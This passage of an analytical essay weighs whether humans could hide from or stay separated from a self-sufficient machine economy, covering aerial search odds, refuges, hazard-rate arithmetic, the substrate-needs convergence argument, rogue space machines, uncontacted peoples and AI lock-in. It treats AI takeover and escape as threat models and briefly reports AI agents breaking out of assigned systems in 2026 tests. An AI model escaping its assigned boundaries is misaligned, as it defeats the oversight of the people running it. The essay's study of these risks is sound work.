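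Ten thousand search aircraft would be a small fleet compared with the more than two million drones Ukraine made in 2024, although most of those were small and could not fly far. If each aircraft used one kilowatt, the fleet would use 10 megawatts, less than a five-thousandth of what data centres use now. Machines would also need repairs, places to recharge and software to spot people, but a machine economy would have all of these. The resources needed for a search would therefore deter machines only if they had almost no interest in finding people.

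One sweep would miss some people. If each sweep has a chance d of finding a particular camp, and the sweeps are independent, the chance that the camp is still hidden after n sweeps is

(1 − d)ⁿ

The fleet could complete about 49 sweeps in 20 years. A camp would have a 0.6% chance of staying hidden throughout if each sweep had a 10% chance of detecting it, or a 61% chance if each sweep had a 1% chance.

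If 100 scattered camps each had an independent 0.6% chance of escaping, there would be about a 44% chance that at least one escaped. But a single surviving camp of 30 people would be far too small to last.

The sweeps might not be independent, either. If every aircraft carried the same camera and the camp was under solid rock, the fiftieth sweep would be no more likely to find it than the first. So permanent cover would help people more than luck or distance, at least until machines used a different kind of sensor.

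### Forest, caves and the open sea

Leaves block ordinary cameras and most body heat, so foragers in a rainforest would be much harder to see than herders on tundra. But forest is poor cover against *lidar*, which maps the ground by firing laser pulses from an aircraft through gaps between the leaves. In 2018, archaeologists announced that lidar had revealed more than 60,000 Maya structures under about 2,100 square kilometres of Guatemalan forest. Most were far more solid than a forager's shelter, but machines could look for paths or for changes between scans. They could also test river water. In 2023, researchers in Florida reported recovering human DNA from a river, so a few samples might show that people lived upstream.

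Caves hide light and heat far better than trees do. From 1942 to 1944, 38 Jews in western Ukraine survived for about a year and a half in two caves while the Germans and their collaborators hunted for them. They could stay out of sight for weeks, but some of them had to go out at night for grain and firewood. Machines that couldn't see into the rock could still watch the entrance and the surrounding land for people leaving to get supplies.

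A boat on the open sea has no cover, but it can move. The oceans cover about 361 million square kilometres, so the same 10,000 aircraft would need about a year for one sweep, and a boat might drift from an unsearched area into one they had already checked. Small boats are also hard to detect from space. In 2024, researchers mapping ships with satellite radar and images found that about three quarters of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking systems, though the researchers could still see the ships. Even a wooden boat that escaped notice at sea would eventually need a harbour, where machines could wait for it.

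Submarines can hide much better. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (Turchin and Green, 2017) estimates that 35 to 70 nuclear submarines are at sea at any time. Water blocks radar and light, so navies find submarines mainly by sound. From the 1950s, the United States followed Soviet submarines across large parts of the Atlantic with seabed microphones, and a machine economy could install many more.

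### Refuges designed for other disasters

Turchin and Green propose turning an old American Ohio-class submarine into a refuge. It has a crew of 155 and carries 24 missiles that weigh 59 tonnes each. Removing the missiles would make room for 1,416 tonnes of supplies, which would last the crew five years at 5 kg per person per day. Corrosion and wear would also limit the submarine to about five years without a major overhaul in port. After that, the crew would have to live on land.

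Hiding in a submarine makes sense for a disaster that passes, because the food and clean air inside could carry people through the worst years of a pandemic or radioactive contamination. Turchin and Green also consider a computer virus that turns the world's robots against people. They think submarines could outlast the attack because the robots would run out of energy, but they do not think submarines would help against a hostile superintelligence. In a machine economy, factories and power plants would keep supplying the robots, so the crew would run out of supplies first.

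Underground bunkers can also support people for only a limited time, and they are easier to find. Switzerland has enough shelter space for its entire population but stocks only four and a half months of food (Beckstead, 2015, *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*). Rock gets about 25°C hotter with each kilometre of depth, so a very deep bunker would need cooling, and the heat it released would make it easier to detect. Turchin and Green add that an enemy would already know where many bunkers are, and that the people inside could not move them.

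Beckstead divides most disasters into those too mild for a refuge to matter and those too severe for it to help. He puts runaway AI in the second group, along with alien invasion, because a powerful hostile force could probably destroy any survivors easily. He thinks refuges might be more useful in a food crisis or a social collapse, where isolation and good organisation could help a small group. Even then, more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples already provide some of the same protection, since they can live without modern technology. Turchin and Green answer that even a 1% better chance of survival is worth considering.

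Other researchers have looked for whole countries that could serve as refuges. *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) ranked 20 island states with more than 250,000 people. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* later scored Australia 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their remoteness would help them keep a disease out, and their industries would help them preserve a technological civilisation, but those industries would also make them obvious targets for machines guarding against a rival AI.

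*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts, pandemics and the loss of electricity and other infrastructure, and found no place resilient to all of them. Australia came closest, but even it would need trade and international cooperation. The review did not include an attack by machines.

Unlike a volcanic eruption or a virus, an intelligent enemy can react to what people do. Machines could study the survivors, try another method and read the published lists of good refuges. During the Second World War, the remoteness of the Kerguelen Islands in the southern Indian Ocean made them useful to German ships as a secret base, and therefore worth searching. Turchin and Green note that the Allies later sent cruisers there to look for the ships.

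Having many refuges also helps less against an enemy that can check them all. Turchin and Green count around a million islands on Earth, and the variety of these islands improves the odds that at least one would escape a natural disaster. But if machines divided them among 10,000 aircraft, each would have 100 islands to search.

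## How long people and machines could be kept apart

The last of the five conditions is that people and machines stay apart for many generations. People who survived the first century beside machines could still lose their refuge in the tenth, because even a very small yearly risk adds up over such long periods.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

The *hazard rate*, h, is the chance per year that the separation fails, given that it has held so far. If h stays the same, the chance that the separation lasts t years is

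S(t) = (1 − h)ᵗ

If the separation had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years but a one in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. For it to have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, the annual risk would have to be about 0.007%.

If the hazard is constant, the separation eventually fails, however small the hazard is. The separation has a real chance of lasting indefinitely only if the hazard keeps falling. If the hazard starts at h₀ and shrinks by a fraction d every year, the yearly hazards add up to h₀/d, and the chance that the separation never fails is about e^(−h₀/d). For example, a hazard that starts at 1% a year and shrinks by 2% a year gives a chance of e^(−0.5), or about 61%.

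For the separation to last indefinitely, the yearly chance that it fails also has to fall fast enough. If that chance is 1/(100 + t) after t years, it starts at 1% and reaches 0.5% after one century and 0.1% after nine. It keeps falling, but the sum of the yearly values grows without limit, so the separation still fails eventually.

| Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
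| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost none |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.007% | 99% | 93% | 50% |
| 1%, falling as 1/(100 + t) | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 1%, shrinking by 2% a year | 65% | 61% | 61% |

The hazard might fall if machines moved most of their industry into space, stopped growing or got better at enforcing a boundary. It might rise if new technology gave them a use for land they had ignored.

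The separation could survive a breach if people or machines repaired it before it spread. If breaches happened once a century on average and somebody repaired nine out of ten in time, the chance of the separation ending in a given year would be 0.1% instead of 1%.

### The argument that separation must fail

The philosopher Forrest Landry thinks that nothing could make the hazard small enough. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, has developed his argument in a series of essays. They call it *substrate-needs convergence*, where the substrate is the material that a machine or an organism consists of. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from self-sufficient machines is not to build them. The argument has five steps:

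1. All hardware wears out, so a machine economy has to make its own spare parts. It therefore runs mines, chemical plants and chip factories.
2. Its parts and programs vary, and those whose effects happen to help them last or get copied become more common. Nobody has to intend this.
3. Machines need conditions that kill people. Making chips requires melting silicon at about 1,400°C, and computers run best in the cold, while people need something close to room temperature all their lives.
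4. No control system can catch every side effect. To correct one, it has to detect the effect, predict the consequences, compare them with what people need, and act in time.
5. The uncorrected effects that favour machines therefore build up until people can't live on Earth.

The argument depends most on its fourth step. Ellen's *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* contrasts a control program, which works only through digital processing, with evolution, which works through every physical interaction between the machines and their surroundings. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, he adds that correction could make matters worse, because if a control system removed every harmful part it could detect, only the harmful parts it couldn't detect would remain.

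Ellen reports Landry's estimate that this process would destroy the world's ecosystems in less than 500 years. Landry expects it to be much faster than biological evolution because machines could reuse existing programs and factories, copy software almost perfectly, and make new parts in days or months. These are good reasons to expect fast change, but they don't show why the limit should be 500 years rather than 50 or 50,000.

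*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of Landry's work for general readers, applies the argument to separation. People would need a barrier between their environment and the machines', and only machines would be strong enough to maintain it. The barrier would have to be perfect forever, because one machine that got through a pinhole could multiply without limit on the other side. Machines would maintain it only if people offered something in return, and people would have nothing to offer, because machines would be better at physical and mental work and would have no use for human reproduction.

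### Which steps hold

Mitchell Porter, who debated the argument with Ellen at length online, thinks it describes a real danger but doesn't prove the danger is unavoidable. He values its attention to machines' physical needs, which may outlast any goal their designers give them. But he sees no proof that a very intelligent machine couldn't keep to values that protect people, if somebody found such values and gave them to it.

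The first two steps are sound. A machine economy makes its own parts by definition, and selection doesn't require intentions, as Bardi also argues. The third step is true of machines' manufacturing needs, but it doesn't follow that the whole planet has to suit machines, since workers in silicon plants already stand a few metres from furnaces at 1,400°C.

Jim Rutt raised a similar doubt when he interviewed Landry on his podcast in 2023. He guessed that all the world's chip factories and data centres would fit into little more than 1,000 square miles (about 2,600 square kilometres), and pointed out that farming has done far more damage to nature (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 183*). Landry replied that pollution from factories spreads beyond them. He expected the harm to appear over a hundred years or more and to become very likely within a thousand. Rutt's guess describes today's industry,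 and a machine economy that kept doubling would soon outgrow that area.

The fourth step shows that control would be incomplete, but not that it would be inadequate. Ellen himself says all control is incomplete, and that the question is whether machines could achieve more control than people would need. Nobody has measured either amount.

Landry also relies on Rice's theorem, a computer science result he explains in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*. Under the theorem, no single method can determine for every possible program whether it will behave in a given way. Rutt objected that engineers can't prove a bridge will survive every earthquake either, but they can make a collapse very unlikely. Landry answered that engineers can use equations to predict how a bridge will respond to a load, but nobody has anything comparable for AI systems, especially once their outputs affect their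 later inputs.

Landry is right about present AI systems, but the theorem doesn't show that the problem is permanent. It rules out a test that works for all programs, but allows proofs about particular ones. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, does what its specification requires. seL4 has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and nobody can yet produce such a proof for a large AI model. Designers could put a program simple enough to verify in charge of the boundary, although the proof wouldn't cover the sensors and robots the program relied on.

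Porter's second objection is that machines don't need to stay on Earth, since they have the rest of the solar system. Ellen replies that this is like expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island. A population of machines couldn't decide to leave unless something coordinated all of its members, and the ones that stayed could still ruin the Earth. Ellen's argument is stronger, because people need every machine that could harm them to leave or hold back.

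Porter also argues that designers and societies can create restraint. Parents teach children to use a toilet, and most Hindus in India have refused to eat beef for centuries even though cattle are all around them. Machines might likewise have an instinct against polluting and a culture that forbids them to exploit living things. Ellen thinks these comparisons fail because people and cows need much the same environment. He adds that almost every machine would have to show restraint, since a small group that didn't could keep growing.

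Whether machines that ignore the boundary become more common depends on enforcement. Suppose one machine in a billion ignores it, and these rule-breakers multiply 10% faster each year than the rest. After about 217 years, there would be as many rule-breakers as other machines. But if inspectors shut down a tenth of the rule-breakers each year, the group would shrink by 1% a year relative to the rest, because 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99. So machines wouldn't have to be perfectly obedient, as long as rule-breakers were removed faster than they gained on the rest.

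By the same calculation, if one in a hundred rule-breakers were undetectable, they would keep multiplying, and inspection would delay the outcome by only about 48 years. But a mine or a solar farm inside a reserve would be hard to miss, so Ellen's argument is more convincing for slow, unmeasured pollution than for machines taking over land.

Porter suggests using many independent safeguards, so that protection would fail only if all of them failed at once. A critic who commented on *The convergent dynamic we missed* proposes that machines check each other's complete software and deactivate any copy that has changed. Ellen says such methods work for simple errors, like a single wrong digit, but not for harm that arises from interactions among many parts that are each working correctly. He also thinks backup systems work well in aircraft because engineers know what can go wrong, whereas machines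 that kept redesigning themselves would face new kinds of failure.

The claims about the barrier are weaker. A pinhole would be fatal only if nobody could find and destroy the machine that came through it. The claim that machines would need payment assumes that they don't care about people. One reader of the summary pointed out that this restates the usual problem of getting an AI to care about people, without showing that it has no solution.

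The argument therefore gives a reason to expect some hazard to remain, but it doesn't prove that separation must fail. If Landry's 500 years meant that separation had an even chance of failing by then, the hazard would be about 0.14% a year. If he overestimated the hazard a hundredfold and the true hazard stayed constant, people would have an even chance of lasting 50,000 years. To refute him completely, someone would have to show that the hazard would keep falling.

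### Wild machines from space

Moravec described how a business failure could let machines escape control without rebelling. In 1995, he told Platt that robot companies might move dangerous research to laboratories in space and radio the results back to Earth. If a company then went bankrupt, the machines in its laboratories would become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife", competing for material and sunlight.

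Moravec had already suggested in 1993 that the laws built into robot companies should require law-abiding companies to act together against rogue ones, and that Earth should have a defence against machines that had gone wild in space. In the interview with Platt, he added antitrust rules to break up companies that became dangerously large. Platt objected that this used a second set of rules to deal with machines that had broken the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. Moravec agreed, and said everything would depend on how well people designed the machines and the laws that controlled them.

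Policing would work best while rogue machines were few. If Earth's defences were a million times stronger than the rogue machines but couldn't grow, rogue machines that doubled every year would match them in 20 years. The defenders would have to find rogue colonies early or grow as fast as the colonies did. Growth on that scale would bring back the heat and land problems that moving industry into space was meant to solve.

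In 2026, AI agents in several tests got out of the computer systems developers had assigned them. This shows that software boundaries can fail early, but not that machines would want people's land or that a boundary enforced by other machines would fail as often.

### How people might end the separation

People could also end the separation themselves, for example by having more children than their land could feed. A population of 10,000 that grew by 1% a year would reach 100,000 in about 230 years. If the refuge could feed no more than that, some people would have to go hungry, limit births or look for land outside. Tikopia's islanders kept their numbers down for centuries, but each generation had to keep up the customs that made this possible.

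Trade is another likely cause of contact, because remote people often want metal. In 1981, a cargo ship ran aground off North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, and the islanders, who reject contact with outsiders, later made tools and arrowheads from its iron. In Peru, members of the isolated Mashco Piro people have come to riverbanks to ask villagers for bananas, machetes and rope. Survivors living beside a machine economy would have an even stronger reason to look for metal, medicine and electronics. If they took these from working machines, machines that had ignored them might start to treat them as pests.

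Some people would leave because life outside looked better or safer. In June 2014, a small isolated group came out of the forest to a village in the Brazilian state of Acre. Its members said outsiders had attacked them and killed many of their relatives. They caught influenza soon after, but a medical team treated them and they recovered. If machines offered medical care or comfortable housing, many people in a refuge would probably accept. That might be good for those who left, but a refuge of 5,000 people that shrank by 1% a year would have about 1,500 after 120 years.

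The Amish, a Christian group in North America that restricts its use of modern technology, show that a community can keep its members while living beside a much richer society. About 85% of their children choose to join the church as adults, and large families have raised their population to around 400,000. But they buy goods from outsiders, use modern hospitals and rely on the state to protect their property, so they have not had to feed and defend themselves alone.

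The most dangerous thing people could do is rebuild AI. Rebuilding it would take a long time in a refuge without factories, but a ban on it would have to last just as long. If each generation had a 99% chance of keeping the ban, the ban would have about a 67% chance of lasting 40 generations, or roughly 1,000 years. Refugees from outside could also end the separation if machines followed them in.

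### The record of uncontacted peoples

Uncontacted peoples are the closest human example of a small population living beside a far more powerful one. Most have some knowledge of the outside world, and many avoid it because of earlier violence. In October 2025, the campaign group Survival International reported at least 196 such groups in ten countries, most of them in the Amazon. It found that logging threatened nearly two thirds of them, mining about 40% and large-scale farming about 20%. Official agencies can be more cautious. Funai, Brazil's agency for Indigenous peoples, has records of 114 isolated groups but has confirmed only 28.

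Survival International warned that half of the groups could disappear within ten years if governments and companies didn't act. That would be a hazard of about 6.7% a year, but the figure is based on a campaign group's warning, not on observed losses.

Older figures from Brazil allow a rough estimate of the real rate. The anthropologist Darcy Ribeiro classified 230 Indigenous groups by how much contact they had with the rest of Brazilian society. He counted 105 isolated groups in 1900 and only 33 in 1957. If no groups became isolated again, about 2% of the isolated groups were lost each year, almost 300 times the rate that would give people an even chance of lasting 10,000 years. Over the same period, 87 of the 230 groups disappeared. Some of their members survived and joined other peoples, but a way of life that had lasted for centuries often ended within one lifetime.

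Disease caused most deaths after contact. In 2015, Robert Walker, Lisa Sattenspiel and Kim Hill published a study of 117 epidemics among 59 Indigenous societies in and around the Amazon between 1875 and 2008. The epidemics killed more than 11,000 people, mostly through measles, influenza and malaria. Among the Nahua of Peru, more than half died within a few years of contact with loggers in 1984. Many groups later recovered. Hamilton, Walker and Kesler found in 2014 that most of Brazil's surviving Indigenous populations had begun to grow within about ten years of contact. Their study couldn't include the groups that had died out, so it makes recovery look more common than it was.

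Machines wouldn't carry measles, so accidental contact with them would probably be less deadly than contact with outsiders has been for isolated peoples in the Amazon. Contact would be more dangerous if it meant that machines had found a use for the land. In the Amazon, too, the people who bring disease have usually come for rubber, timber, gold or pasture.

State protection has made a large difference to isolated peoples. For most of the twentieth century, Brazilian officials tried to attract isolated groups by leaving them metal tools and other gifts. In 1987, the government began to leave such groups alone and protect their land. Funai, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, estimates that the population of the Massaco territory, which the government set aside for an isolated people, has at least doubled since the early 1990s, to between 200 and 250. India bans boats from approaching North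 Sentinel Island, but an American missionary got there in 2018 and the islanders killed him. Another American landed in 2025 and left a coconut and a can of Diet Coke on the beach.

Protection can also come too late to save a people. One man lived alone in the Brazilian forest for about 26 years after settlers and ranchers had killed the rest of his people. Officials kept ranchers off his land and sometimes left him tools and seeds. They found him dead in 2022.

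Uncontacted peoples have almost nothing that a modern state needs to buy, yet Brazil and India have protected them at some cost. This counts against Landry's claim that a stronger party maintains a barrier only in exchange for payment. But voters and officials recognise these peoples as fellow humans, and indifferent machines would have no such reason to protect them. Where the protection works, they live on reserves granted by the state. Without it, remoteness has often kept them isolated only until somebody wanted their land.

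### How often protected areas are lost

Nature reserves offer a larger record of promises to leave land alone. In 2019, Rachel Golden Kroner and colleagues published a study of laws that shrank protected areas, abolished them or allowed more human activity in them. They found 3,749 such changes in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018. Governments removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres and weakened the rules for another 1.66 million. About 62% of the changes were connected with mining, oil and gas, large-scale farming, roads or other industrial development.

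The area that lost all protection equals only about 2% of the land now protected. This is encouraging, but governments began protecting roughly half of today's protected land after 1990, so most of it has not been protected for long. About 78% of the recorded changes happened after 2000, partly because there were more reserves and better records by then. The figures also leave out illegal use. Jones and colleagues estimated in 2018 that intense human activity, such as farming or road building, affected about a third of the world's protected land.

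Reserves may also have lasted partly because few people wanted the land. In 2009, Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff found that protected areas in most countries tend to be higher, steeper and farther from roads and cities than other land. The survival of reserves is therefore weak evidence that machines would give up land they could profitably use.

Some losses are reversible. President Trump cut Bears Ears National Monument in Utah by about 85% in 2017, and President Biden restored it in 2021. Four years is a short time for rock formations and canyons, but people who depend on the land for food can't survive that long without it. If machines cleared a human refuge and reversed the decision a year later, all its inhabitants might already be dead.

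### Whether machines could keep a rule forever

Reserves set up by people are vulnerable partly because new voters and officials can change the law. Machine institutions might be much more stable. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could let an institution preserve and pursue almost any set of goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They call this *lock-in*.

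They base this on several differences between people and software. People die, and their successors may want something else, but an AI system can keep running or start again from a stored copy. The meaning of written laws also changes as new judges interpret them. An institution could avoid this by storing AI systems that understood the original intention of its laws and running them again whenever a question arose. It could also test new systems before giving them power, and keep copies far apart so that no single disaster destroyed them all.

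Storing a rule accurately is the easiest part. Suppose an institution keeps eleven copies of a rule, each with an independent 1% chance of being corrupted in any year, and restores them all to match the majority at the end of each year. The rule is lost only if at least six copies are corrupted in the same year. The chance of that is about one in 2.3 billion per year, or about 0.04% over a million years.

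Extra copies wouldn't help against a fault that affected all of them. If the program that compared the copies had a 0.1% yearly chance of replacing the rule with an error, that chance would be the same with eleven copies or eleven million. Ellen's objection still applies, because machines could remember a rule perfectly and fail to notice that their factories were slowly poisoning the people it was meant to protect. Finnveden and his colleagues therefore make a better case that machines could keep the same intentions than that they could foresee every effect of their actions.

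Their argument also depends on most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to create the institution and make it strong enough to defend itself. Competing machine economies wouldn't meet this condition unless they could enforce an agreement. If one institution did have full control, the only outside threats might be rare natural disasters or aliens. Its hazard could then fall as it removed rivals, improved its defences and spread to other planets.

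A permanent rule would protect people only if it were well designed. A rule that reserved a fixed area of land for them would be useless if the climate there became too hot. A better rule would also cover air, water and temperature, and would allow the borders to move. Lock-in could just as reliably preserve a bad rule, such as one that gave people too little land or never let them leave.

Someone would also have to adopt the rule. People might do so while they still controlled the machines, or machines that cared slightly about people might do it later. Lock-in would protect a granted reserve but not an unused niche, because machines locked into goals that gave no weight to people would still take land as soon as it became worth using. An unused niche could last indefinitely only if the machine economy stopped growing and no new technology ever made the land useful.
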